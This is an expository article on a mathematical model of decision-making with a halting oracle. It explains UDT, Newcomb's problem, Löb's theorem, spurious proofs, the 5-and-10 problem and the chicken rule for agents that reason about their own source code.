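# Decision procedures with a halting oracle: how an agent can reason about the results of its own computation

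## Halting oracles, provability and programs that contain their own decision-maker

A decision procedure with a halting oracle is a mathematical model of choice in which the decision-maker, or agent, and its world are both computer programs. The agent can consult a halting oracle, a device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, which no real computer can do. This lets it determine in finite time whether a chosen formal system can prove a given statement about the consequences of the agent's output. The model dates from December 2011, when *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the early work on the subject took place. It gave exact results for some problems in which an agent's choice and someone else's prediction of that choice come from the same computation.

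Nobody can build such an agent, and the people who devised it did not plan to. In the discussion under the post, its author explains that the aim was to define mathematically what optimising means when the optimiser is part of the world it acts on, and that the research was not yet at the stage of making a good optimiser.

### A world that runs the agent as a subroutine

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A very reliable predictor filled the second box beforehand, and put the $1,000,000 there only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The argument for taking both is that the contents can no longer change, so the first box always adds $1,000. The opposing argument is that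 agents who take only the second box end up with far more.

The 2011 post turns the story into a short program, the universe program U, which runs the agent program A as a subroutine. Slightly rewritten, it is this:

```
def U():
    second_box = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return second_box
    else:
        return second_box + 1000
```

A returns 1 for taking only the second box and 2 for taking both, and U returns the agent's utility. The first call to A is the prediction and the second is the act. The predictor is perfect because it runs A itself. A takes no input and uses no randomness, so both calls return the same value, and U returns 1,000,000 if that value is 1 and 1,000 if it is 2. The calls would have to return different values to produce the two other outcomes that the verbal puzzle seems to allow: 1,001,000 for taking both boxes after a wrong prediction,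 and 0 for taking one box after a wrong prediction.

To reason about its situation, A needs the source code of U, which includes A's own source. A full copy of U cannot simply be written into A, because that copy would contain A, and so another copy of U. The recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, provides a way around this. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, for every computable function f(n, y) there is a program, with number n in a fixed list of all programs, that computes f(n, y) on every input y. A programmer may therefore write a program as though it had a variable holding its own source, and a real program that behaves this way is guaranteed to exist. One common construction stores a template of the program as data and rebuilds the complete text by inserting the template into itself. The proof needs little more than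 a numbering of programs and a mechanical way to fix one of a program's inputs, both of which are also available for programs that call an oracle.

The source of U doesn't mark where the agent is. U might contain a second copy of A with every variable renamed, and A would have to work out that the copy behaves the same way A does. This point comes from the author's reply to a reader of the 2011 post who assumed that A receives U already divided into "agent" and "everything else". If someone scrambles U into a different program, and the agent's formal system proves the two equivalent, the agent can use that proof and act as before.

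An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, chooses the output whose logical consequences for the whole world are best. It does not first update on its observations and then look for the best act in the situation it seems to be in. In Newcomb's problem, A returning 1 has the consequence that U returns 1,000,000, and A returning 2 has the consequence that U returns 1,000, so an agent that follows UDT returns 1.

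That recommendation depends heavily on the phrase "logical consequences". One way to make it precise is to fix a formal system S, a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and have A search for proofs in S of statements such as "if A returns 1, then U returns 1,000,000". If A stops after checking proofs up to a certain length, its behaviour depends on a constant that someone chose by hand and that nothing in U determines. If A sets no limit and S contains no such proof, A searches forever and returns nothing.

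### The halting problem and Turing's oracles

An agent could escape this choice if it could tell in advance whether a search will end, but no program can do that for all searches. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the familiar proof. Suppose that some subroutine correctly decides, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then use it to write a program q that takes the text of a program p as its input. q calls the subroutine to check whether p halts when given its own text, then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When q is run on its own text, it therefore halts if the subroutine reports that it does not, and runs forever if the subroutine reports that it halts. Either way the subroutine is wrong about q, so no such subroutine exists.

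Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find neither the halting problem nor this proof there. Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Turing's undecidable problem was whether a program prints infinitely many binary digits, which he called being circle-free. That problem is strictly harder than the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu still think a qualified attribution to Turing is reasonable, since he supplied nearly all the machinery.

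In 1939 Turing asked what a machine could do if it had outside help with a problem of this sort. He described an ordinary machine that can also put questions to an "oracle" and receive correct answers. He said nothing about how the oracle works except that it could not be a machine. In the modern version, the machine has an extra read-only tape that holds the answers to all questions of the permitted type from the start. A halting oracle answers questions of the form "does program p halt on input x?", where p is an ordinary program.

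A halting oracle could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test these numbers in order and stop at the first exception, and the oracle would report whether the program stops. Turing's oracle was stronger. It decided problems equivalent to circle-freeness, such as whether a program that prints a digit for every new pair of twin primes will go on printing forever. A halting oracle cannot decide all questions about whether a program will print forever.

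The oracle also fails on programs that call it. The argument about q applies almost unchanged, as Hamkins and Nenu remark for oracle machines in general. Suppose the oracle gave correct answers about programs that use it. Then q could call the oracle instead of the subroutine, q would be one of the programs the oracle covers, and running q on itself would again make the answer wrong. A commenter on the 2011 post describes the same problem by saying that L cannot be defined as "the set of programs with an oracle for L that halt", because that definition already needs L.

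Deciding whether programs with a halting oracle halt takes a stronger device, a double halting oracle. Programs that call the double oracle are beyond its reach in their turn, and so on up a ladder of oracles that has no top. (Oracles that answer questions about their own users do exist in a later part of this literature, but they have to randomise some of their answers.)

This seems to be a problem for the agent, because A calls the halting oracle and U runs A, so U calls the oracle too. The question "Does U return 1,000,000?" is therefore about an oracle-calling program, and A's oracle is not defined for such questions. Giving A a double oracle would not help, because A and U would then both call the double oracle.

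### Asking what S proves

The agent can avoid this problem by asking the oracle about proofs. A proof in S is a finite string of symbols, and a simple program can check whether a given string is a correct proof of a given statement P. Another program can therefore check all strings in order of length and stop if it finds a proof of P. This search program calls no oracle, so a halting oracle can answer whether it ever stops, and the answer is yes exactly when S proves P.

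P can describe anything that the language of S can express, including a program that calls the oracle. The search handles P as a string of symbols and never runs the program that P describes, much as a mathematician can prove theorems about oracle machines without having one. The commenter on the 2011 post who doubted that a halting oracle could help a program like A accepted this answer from the post's author. A halting oracle used only to check whether such proof searches halt is a provability oracle.

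An ordinary program can confirm that S proves P by finding the proof, but it can never report that S does not prove P, because the next string might be a proof. The oracle can settle this by determining whether the search ever halts. It also helps with questions that require finding an unknown value. To learn what utility S attaches to action 1, A can use the oracle to check whether a search over all strings and all numbers u for a proof of "if A returns 1, then U returns u" ever halts. If it does, A can run the search and read off u.

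In exchange, the agent learns from the provability oracle only what S proves about U, which may not include everything that is true of U. How much S proves depends partly on what it assumes about the oracle. In Newcomb's problem, S needs to assume very little. If A returns 1, the first call puts 1,000,000 in the second box and the second call makes U return the contents of that box, so U returns 1,000,000. This proof doesn't analyze A's code, but it does require both calls to return the same value. Because A consults an oracle, that holds only if the oracle gives identical answers to identical queries. According to the 2011 post, the proof "seems to go through" when S contains no other assumption about the oracle.

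S may also contain a full definition of the halting oracle, because arithmetic can express "program p halts" as the claim that some number codes a complete, finished run of p. The author thought this stronger assumption was also harmless, but gave no proof. An ordinary program must still be able to recognise the axioms of S, since otherwise the search for proofs would not be an ordinary program. S therefore cannot include the complete list of the oracle's answers as axioms. It can describe the oracle correctly and still leave most of its particular answers undecided.

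### Soundness, consistency and Löb's theorem

In most of this work S is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Programs, statements and proofs all have code numbers, so PA can express claims about programs and about its own proofs. The formula □P, read "box P", stands for the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of P. This notation comes from provability logic, which later work uses to describe these agents. *A primer on provability logic* explains for that purpose that each box means "is provable in PA" and that a formula without variables translates step by step into a sentence of arithmetic. When A asks the provability oracle about P, the oracle returns the truth value of □P.

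What A can conclude from such an answer depends on whether S is sound and whether it is consistent. S is sound if everything it proves about numbers and programs is true, and consistent if it proves no contradiction. A sound system is consistent, since contradictions are false, but a consistent system may still prove falsehoods. Suppose S proves "A does not return 1" and A then returns 1. S is unsound, because it has proved something false. It is inconsistent only if it also proves "A returns 1", and nothing described so far implies that it does. The 2011 post originally used "inconsistent" at such a point, but this was changed to "unsound" after a reader objected.

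PA is sound, as nearly all mathematicians believe, but it cannot prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem of 1931 that no consistent system of this kind, if it is at least as strong as basic arithmetic, can prove that it is consistent. In box notation, with ⊥ for a contradiction, PA does not prove ¬□⊥ unless PA is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem generalises this. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 what can be said about a sentence that asserts its own provability, and Martin Löb answered in 1955. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") only if it already proves P. PA proves that Henkin's sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the sentence itself.

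The theorem surprises most people because every instance of □P → P is true if PA is sound, so one might expect PA to prove them all. It can be derived from Gödel's theorem. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and let T be PA with the extra axiom ¬P. Then T proves ¬□P, which means that PA does not prove P. T also proves that if PA does not prove P, then adding ¬P to PA produces no contradiction. So T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since PA together with ¬P yields a contradiction, PA proves P. Gödel's theorem is the special case where P is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ expresses the consistency of PA.

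Löb relied on three facts about □, and most proofs about these agents use them too. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. PA proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q. And PA proves that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable (□P → □□P).

These theorems imply that a proof in S cannot assume that S is sound, so A cannot find a proof in S that relies on the principle "S would never prove this unless it were true". Someone studying A from outside can use that principle if they work in a stronger system. These two standpoints are easy to confuse. One reader of the 2011 post argued that the post's proof must refute itself, because it establishes which action A takes, while S, if sound, does not prove this. He was told that S could be PA while the proof about A uses a stronger system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which proves that PA is sound.

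If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it does not prove "PA is consistent", so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a system that is consistent but unsound. Like every consistent system of this type, it has a model, a structure of objects in which all its axioms hold, including those of PA. In this model, some object p counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction in PA. This p cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it codes no such proof. Instead, p comes after all the ordinary numbers in the model's ordering. Logicians call such objects nonstandard numbers. Seen from outside the model, the "proof" that p codes has infinitely many steps and so is not a proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, □P holds in the model for every P. PA therefore cannot rule out that A's provability oracle answers yes to every question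 about PA, although the real oracle, if PA is consistent, never answers yes when asked whether PA proves a contradiction.

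## 2009 to 2011: agents that search for proofs about their own actions, without an oracle

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) described UDT for an agent that has its own source code and a string containing all its memories and observations, and must choose a string to output. Dai reasoned that if the agent's program returned a particular string, every program that calls it as a subroutine would receive that string, and the agent could trace the effects through the rest of the calling program. The choice would also affect programs that never call the agent's program but call a different subroutine that always gives the same output. Dai called this wider class of effects logical consequences, and treated the physical universe as another program that contains the agent.

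The agent outputs the string with the highest expected utility. To compute expected utility, it needs probabilities for what each program will do given each possible output. Dai assigned this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but did not specify how it works, because nobody knew how to handle uncertainty about mathematics. In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs, and only then looks up its actual input. McAllister (2011) stated the revised rule formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The expected utility of a mapping f is the sum, over all possible execution histories E, of M(f, E) times the utility of E, where M is the mathematical intuition, which is still unspecified. The agent program A in Newcomb's problem takes no input, so its mapping is just an action.

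### The bounded proof search

In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who later wrote the halting-oracle post, proposed a proof search to do the work of M. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gave an algorithm that amounts to this, where N is a fixed maximum length:

```
def A():
    for each proof of length at most N:
        if it proves "A()=a → U()=u" for some a and u:
            record the pair (a, u)
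    return the a from the pair with the largest u
```

In Newcomb's problem, A quickly finds proofs of "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000", and returns 1. The search always ends because there are only finitely many proofs of length at most N. A never runs U, because U would call A again and the calls would never end. If A finds no proof of the right form, it can return an arbitrary action.

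The algorithm seems like it should fail, because A is deterministic. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If A returns 1, then "A()=2" is false, so "A()=2 → U()=u" is true for every u. An agent that relied on such true conditionals could therefore do anything. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave an example in which U returns 1,000 if A returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose A's mathematical intuition gives 99% probability to "A()=1 → U()=1" and to "A()=2 → U()=5". A then returns 2 and receives 5, and both statements are true, the first because A did not return 1. So A could choose the worse action even if its mathematical intuition gave high probability only to true statements.

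Slepnev's agent avoids this because it uses only conditionals that it has proved. Suppose it found proofs of both "A()=2 → U()=1,000" and "A()=2 → U()=2,000". U returns only one value, so these would imply in PA that A does not return 2. A few more lines would prove "A()=2 → U()=1,000,000,000". A would record this pair too, and would return 2 because no other action was paired with as high a utility. PA would then have proved something false about A. If PA is sound, A therefore cannot find both of the first proofs, unless they are so close to length N that the extra lines would not fit.

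PA proves that A does not return 2, because A is a program that halts and PA can prove the result of any such computation by writing out every step. But by the argument above, this proof must be longer than N or very close to it, so A cannot use it. A also cannot reproduce the argument itself. Even after finding the two natural conditionals, A would have to show that the search would not find a conflicting proof later, which in general requires assuming that PA is consistent.

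This protection requires that A finish its search before acting and that it take the largest utility it has found. An agent that accepts the first conditional it finds for each action is not protected.

### Why A does not simply try out each action

Several readers asked why A needs proofs, since it could replace every call to A in U with the constant 1, run the modified program, do the same with 2, and return whichever number produced the higher output. Slepnev conceded that his algorithm adds little to this method when the calls are easy to find.

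The two methods come apart when the calls are hidden, as in an example from Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*. In this version of Newcomb's problem the predictor is a separate program, B, whose code looks nothing like A's but which always returns the same value:

```
def U():
    second_box = 1000000 if B() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return second_box
    else:
        return second_box + 1000
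```

Replacing the visible call to A does not change what B returns. Whatever B returns, substituting 2 for the call gives 1,000 more than substituting 1, so A returns 2. B then also returns 2, and U returns 1,000. If a proof-searching agent can prove within its limit that A and B return the same value, it can prove that returning 1 leads to 1,000,000.

Nesov concluded that U should be a constant program, one without parameters, so the agent has to find out how U's output depends on its decision. He called this ambient control, since the agent may affect the result from anywhere in the program. He called a proved statement that justifies an action a "moral argument". In Newcomb's problem, the moral argument is the conjunction of "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000". One of these implications must be vacuous, meaning true only because its "if" part is false, but A normally cannot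 prove which one before it decides.

A more general form of substitution, considered in Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), is to search for proofs about what U returns when another policy replaces A. This evaluates every policy correctly if U's payoff depends only on the action. Benson-Tilsen still keeps the conditionals about A, because the aim is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. More recently, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* has proposed that the agent reason about specially constructed counterfactual agents instead of itself. Any such method has to settle whether B's output changes when the stand-in's does, which is the dependence A was supposed to discover.

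### The 5-and-10 problem

In the 5-and-10 problem, U returns 5 if A takes $5 and 10 if A takes $10, and there is no predictor. A should take $10. "A()=5" means that A takes $5, and "A()=10" means that A takes $10. If A keeps only the first conditional it finds for each action, it can end up with $5. The following derivation, slightly condensed from Benson-Tilsen, shows how. Asterisks mark two steps that are not always available.

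1. PA proves A()=5 → U()=5, which follows from the code of U.
2. PA therefore proves □[A()=5 → U()=5].
3. (∗) PA proves that A finds this conditional, and so assigns utility 5 to taking $5.
4. PA proves □[A()=5] → □[A()≠10], because A returns only one value.
5. PA proves □[A()=5] → □[A()=10 → U()=0], because a conditional follows from the denial of its "if" part.
6. (∗) PA proves that if □[A()=5], then A finds the conditional A()=10 → U()=0, and so assigns utility 0 to taking $10.
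7. PA proves □[A()=5] → A()=5, because A would be comparing 5 with 0.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()=5.

PA is sound, so every statement the derivation proves is true. A does take $5, and "A()=10 → U()=0" is true because A does not take $10. But its proof doesn't help A choose, since the same argument would work with any other number in place of 0. A proof is called spurious if it establishes "if A returns a, the utility is u" only because the system can refute "A returns a".

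The starred steps go from "there is a proof" to "A finds that proof", and PA can justify this only if it has enough information about the order of A's search. In line 6, PA must be able to prove that if A()=10 → U()=0 has a proof, A reaches it before any proof that gives a different utility for taking $10, including the natural proof that gives 10. This would hold if A's code tested the utility 0 first for taking $10, and line 3 would hold if it tested the utility 5 first for taking $5. The steps cannot be valid for every search order, because the same reasoning with the actions exchanged would then prove A()=10, and PA would be inconsistent. (Benson-Tilsen goes on to prove which action results from which order.)

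The derivation also assumes that A can find any proof that exists. If A's search has a length limit, a proof may exist but be too long for A to find. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem gives no information about proof length, but later authors proved bounded versions that do.

The derivation fails at line 7 for Slepnev's original agent. If PA had a proof of A()≠10 well under the limit, A would also find proofs that taking $10 yields a billion, so it would take the $10.

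A comment under *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole problem to using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if I took $10?". This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't provide a replacement for the logical "if", which allowed A to connect its own output with B's.

### A valid proof that leads to the wrong action

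Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and Nesov and another LessWrong user, orthonormal, asked for a precise example. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, supplied one that March, three months after the oracle model. His agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The payoffs are again 5 and 10:

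```
def A(P):
    if P correctly proves, for some a and u,
       "A(Q())=a → U()=u, and A(Q())≠a → U()≤u":
        return a
    otherwise choose an action in some other way

def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10
```

A proof P cannot be long enough to contain a statement about A(P), because that statement would have to include all of P. The statement can instead mention Q, a short program that supplies P.

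Let X be the statement "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns it. X and Q refer to each other, which the recursion theorem allows. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, A checks it and returns 1, and U returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is vacuously true because A returned 1. So X is true if it is provable. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and A returns 1 and receives 5 when it could have had 10.

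A accepted only a valid proof of a true statement. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent cannot safely use just any mathematical intuition module that is guaranteed to produce valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to arbitrary actions. This goes further than the earlier example with probabilities, where the misleading statements were true but A had no proof of them. In a comment, Nesov attributed the problem to Q's selectiveness. An ordinary proof search accepts any proof of the right form, while Q skips the natural proofs and keeps searching until it finds the spurious one, which Löb's theorem guarantees it will.

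Q was designed to mislead, so the example does not show that an agent with an ordinary search would be misled. Orthonormal asked whether someone could write a U that misleads an agent that searches proofs in order of length and acts on the first one of the right form, and Slepnev did not know. Another commenter, gRR, offered several constructions, but Slepnev found gaps in the arguments for them, and the discussion left the question open.

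### Shortest proofs, random deviations and the length limit

A natural remedy is to trust the shortest proof, on the assumption that a spurious argument must take a detour through facts about A's own behaviour. Slepnev's post gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose U performs a long computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is better has to follow that computation to its end. The spurious proof for action 1 can skip it, since it relies on A never reaching that branch, so its length hardly changes. With a long enough computation, the spurious proof is the shorter one. An agent that began with the actions likely to have short proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time, could find it first. If the long branch returned 0 and not 10, the same agent might take the right action on the strength of a spurious proof, and its success would conceal the fault. (Scott Garrabrant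 later made a more general conjecture about proof length and counterfactuals, to which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* replies.)

A commenter on the 2012 post, Dmytry, suggested giving A a small chance of changing its mind at random. PA could then never prove that A will not take an action, which is the step that spurious proofs depend on. Slepnev replied that A would have to compare expected utilities, since its action would no longer be a fixed logical fact. He thought this was easy to arrange, but saw a more serious difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where U runs A twice. If both runs use the same random variable, whoever wrote U has in effect told A where its copies are, which A was supposed to work out for itself. If the runs use independent variables, a random change in A's action does not come with a matching change in the prediction.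 A would then find that taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the prediction was. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, the view that an agent should consider only what its act causes.

Dmytry objected that every physical agent has some independent randomness, so a theory that cannot handle it is of little use. Slepnev answered that proof-searching agents can handle randomness in the world, and that he objected to relying on it to remove spurious proofs. The idea returned in later work as epsilon exploration, in which an agent takes every action with some small probability. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes it as one attempted fix for the same problem in agents that reason with probabilities.

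That leaves Slepnev's original arrangement, in which A searches all proofs up to length N and then chooses the action with the largest utility it has found. This resists spurious proofs, but N must be picked by hand because nothing in the problem determines it. If N is too small for the search to find the natural proofs, A has nothing to act on. How large N must be also depends on how U is written. As a commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post observed, an agent with finite resources may be able to prove something about one program but not about another that always gives the same result. An agent with a halting oracle doesn't need N, but it needs another protection against spurious proofs. In the December 2011 model this was the chicken rule, Nesov's suggestion that if S proves A will not take some action, A should take that action at once.

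## December 2011: an agent with a halting oracle

The chicken rule is older than the oracle model. Nesov stated it in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." He and others were then discussing agents without oracles on a decision theory mailing list, looking for conditions that would guarantee an agent finds the intended proofs about its actions. Late that year Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the chicken rule gives a much nicer result in that setting. Slepnev published the result a few days later as *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, crediting the basic idea to Nesov and himself. This history comes from Nesov's comment under the post, which Slepnev confirmed.

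### The algorithm

The agent A has a finite list of possible actions and a formal system S, such as PA. It uses the halting oracle only to find out what S proves. Slightly rewritten, its program is this:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A()≠a":
            return a
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A()=a → U()=u" for some u:
            record the pair (a, u)
        else:
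            fail
    return the a from the pair with the largest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The second loop looks for one provable utility for each action. If some action has none, A gives up. Otherwise A returns the action with the highest utility it found.

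Both loops end because each calls the oracle once per action, and A searches for u only after an oracle call shows that the search will succeed.

One reader asked why A was needed, since a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem. Slepnev answered that the same A works for many different universe programs. A has to deduce from the source code of U that 1 is the right answer.

### Taking one box in Newcomb's problem

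The proof that A returns 1 in Newcomb's problem assumes that S is sound. It consists of two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000". Both statements follow from the source of U, without any analysis of A.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose that S also proved "A()=1 → U()=42". U returns only one value, so S could combine this with Lemma 1 and prove A()≠1. The chicken rule would then make A return 1, and S would have proved something false. The same argument applies to action 2. (If S refuted both actions, A would return whichever it checked first, and S would again have proved something false.)

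So if S is sound, the chicken rule never takes effect. In the second loop, A finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, the only values there are to find. It returns 1, and U returns 1,000,000.

The end of Lemma 2's proof uses the soundness of S. At that point S has proved that A will not take an action, and A takes it, so S has proved something false but is not necessarily inconsistent. A lemma in the discussion under the post assumes only that S is consistent and contains the definition of the oracle. It shows that S then never proves that A won't take the first action that A checks. Suppose that action is 1, and S proves A()≠1. S can then prove that it proves this, and can also prove from A's code that A returns 1 in that case. So S also proves A()=1, which is a contradiction.

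This argument does not carry over to action 2. A reaches the second check only if S does not refute action 1, and S cannot prove that it does not refute action 1. To see what can go wrong, let S be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". This S is consistent but unsound. Suppose A faces Newcomb's problem and checks action 1 first.

1. S proves that S is inconsistent, since any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in S.
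2. An inconsistent system proves everything, so S proves that S proves A()≠1.
3. S therefore proves that the chicken rule makes A return 1, and so it proves A()=1.
4. It follows that S proves A()≠2.
5. S is in fact consistent, so it does not prove A()≠1.
6. The oracle answers no when A asks about action 1 and yes when A asks about action 2, so A returns 2.

A takes both boxes and receives 1,000 without comparing utilities, so it would have done the same if the boxes had held a billion dollars.

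With two actions, a consistent S can fail in this way only if it proves its own inconsistency. Suppose S proves A()≠2. S then also proves that A would return 2 unless the chicken rule had already made it return 1. Together, these let S prove that it also proves A()≠1. The argument about the first action can be carried out in S, so S proves that it is inconsistent. If PA is sound, it does not prove its own inconsistency, so the agent is safe with PA.

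### The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy

Slepnev remarks that the proof transfers easily to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

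An agent that follows causal decision theory defects, even against an exact copy of itself. It treats the other player's choice as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is higher by 1 whatever p is. Soares and Fallenstein note that many decision theorists accept this conclusion, but they themselves reject it because the two choices cannot differ.

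As a universe program that returns the first player's payoff, the game is:

```
def U():
    me = A()
    other = A()
    if me == C and other == C: return 2
    if me == D and other == D: return 1
    if me == D and other == C: return 3
    return 0
```

S proves that both calls return the same value, so it proves "A()=C → U()=2" and "A()=D → U()=1". Suppose it also proved "A()=D → U()=3", the outcome in which A exploits its copy. Since S also proves that defecting yields 1, it would then prove A()≠D. The chicken rule would make A defect, so S would be unsound. For the same reason, S can't prove any other utility for either action. A compares 2 with 1 and cooperates to maximize its own payoff, since U doesn't include the other player's.

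The second call could run a differently written copy of A, as long as S can prove that the copy always returns the same value as A. The argument does not cover opponents that merely resemble A, which turned out to be much harder to handle.

### What the oracle contributes and what the chicken rule contributes

The oracle removes the length limit N from the earlier bounded search, since A can consider every proof in S and still halt. But it also means that S can no longer prove what A will choose. When A was an ordinary program that halts, PA could prove what A returns by writing out the whole computation. The new agent's computation includes steps where the oracle answers that S has no proof of some statement. S cannot verify these answers by writing out more steps, because no finite computation confirms that a proof doesn't exist.

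But the oracle does not prevent spurious proofs, and in one respect makes them easier to obtain. The derivation in the 5-and-10 problem had two doubtful steps from "there is a proof" to "A finds that proof". Benson-Tilsen points out that these two statements are equivalent for an agent with a halting oracle. An oracle agent without the chicken rule can therefore take the $5 if it tests the possible utilities in an unlucky order.

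The chicken rule blocks this derivation. To apply Löb's theorem, S must prove that if "A()=5" is provable, then A takes $5. But with the chicken rule, a consistent S that proved A()=5 would also prove A()≠10, and A would take the $10, so S can no longer prove this premise.

More generally, the chicken rule ensures that a sound S proves at most one utility for each action, because proofs of two different utilities for the same action would together imply that A doesn't take it. The order in which A searches in the second loop therefore no longer matters, since the first utility it finds for an action is the only one it can find.

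This unlimited form of the chicken rule also depends on the oracle. An ordinary program that searched all proofs for a refutation of one of its own actions would search forever, since a sound S contains no such refutation.

Under the chicken rule, A must take an action if S proves that A won't take it, which may seem excessive. A commenter proposed a milder rule that drops the first loop and chooses the action with the highest utility among those that S does not refute. The reply was that S would then determine the action. If S proves that A takes some action, it refutes all the others, so A takes that action whatever its utility. The reply's term for this was fatalist decision-making, in which the agent works out what the laws of nature imply it will do when it should work out what to do. Under the chicken rule, a proof that A takes one action would make A take another, so a sound S contains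 no such proof.

Another consequence is that S remains consistent if we add the axiom "A()=a", for any action a, so each action has a coherent theory of what would follow from it, even though A takes only one. A commenter at first thought this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. The commenter then pointed out that we could get such theories more easily by replacing A with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse. But that requires finding every instance of A in the world, and if we could do that, we would already have solved the problem the theories were meant to solve.

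Benson-Tilsen considers the chicken rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution", because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge on purpose. He also finds it unclear whether a UDT agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own source code. When S is sound, the rule never directly changes what A does, but it affects what S proves about actions A does not take. Later work found problems in which this leads A to the wrong choice.

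### Why S cannot prove the choice that a stronger system can

The proof that A returns 1 in Newcomb's problem is short, but S cannot reproduce it. S proves Lemma 1, but Slepnev confirmed to a reader that it cannot prove Lemma 2.

The obstacle is the statement "S does not prove A()≠2". An inconsistent system proves everything, so if there is a statement S does not prove, S is consistent. If S could prove that it does not prove A()≠2, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. S can prove that if the chicken rule never takes effect and S proves only the natural utilities, then A returns 1, but it cannot prove that these conditions hold.

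Let S be PA, and let A check action 1 first. In a model where "PA is inconsistent" holds, the oracle answers yes to A's first question, so A returns 1 by the chicken rule. PA also has models in which PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. In these, A returns 2, for the same reasons as in the six steps above. PA proves only what holds in all its models, so it proves neither A()=1 nor A()=2. The real A also returns 1, but by comparing the utilities.

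ZFC can prove that A returns 1, because it proves that PA is sound. When there are only two actions, a weaker theory is enough. PA with the added axiom "PA does not prove its own inconsistency" works, because the argument about the second action requires only this added assumption.

The reader who thought that the post's proof must refute itself argued that any system that proves both lemmas also proves A()=1, and so proves A()≠2. If A used that system as S, the chicken rule would make A return 2, and the system would be unsound. This is correct for an agent that uses that system, but the A in the proof checks only for proofs in PA, so a theorem of ZFC that PA cannot prove doesn't affect it. An agent that used ZFC in place of PA would also take one box if ZFC is sound, but proving that it does would require a system stronger than ZFC.

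Another reader claimed that a perfect oracle inside the universe allows a contradiction, but his example does not produce one. He described an agent with two actions, a and b, that returns b if S proves A()=a and returns a otherwise. If S is sound, it cannot prove A()=a, because the agent would then return b. The oracle correctly reports that there is no proof, and the agent returns a. A()=a is therefore true but not provable in S. Slepnev replied that no oracle can answer every question about programs that call it, but that the answers it can give are enough for A to decide.

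### Optimal relative to S

It is hard to define the best action in a deterministic world. Only one action happens, so every statement "if A had returned something else, the utility would be u" is true in the ordinary logical sense. If S proves exactly one utility for each action, the 2011 model defines the optimal action as the one with the highest provable utility. If S is also sound, A will return that action. The model requires a halting oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein consider forgivable in a definition that nobody intends to run.

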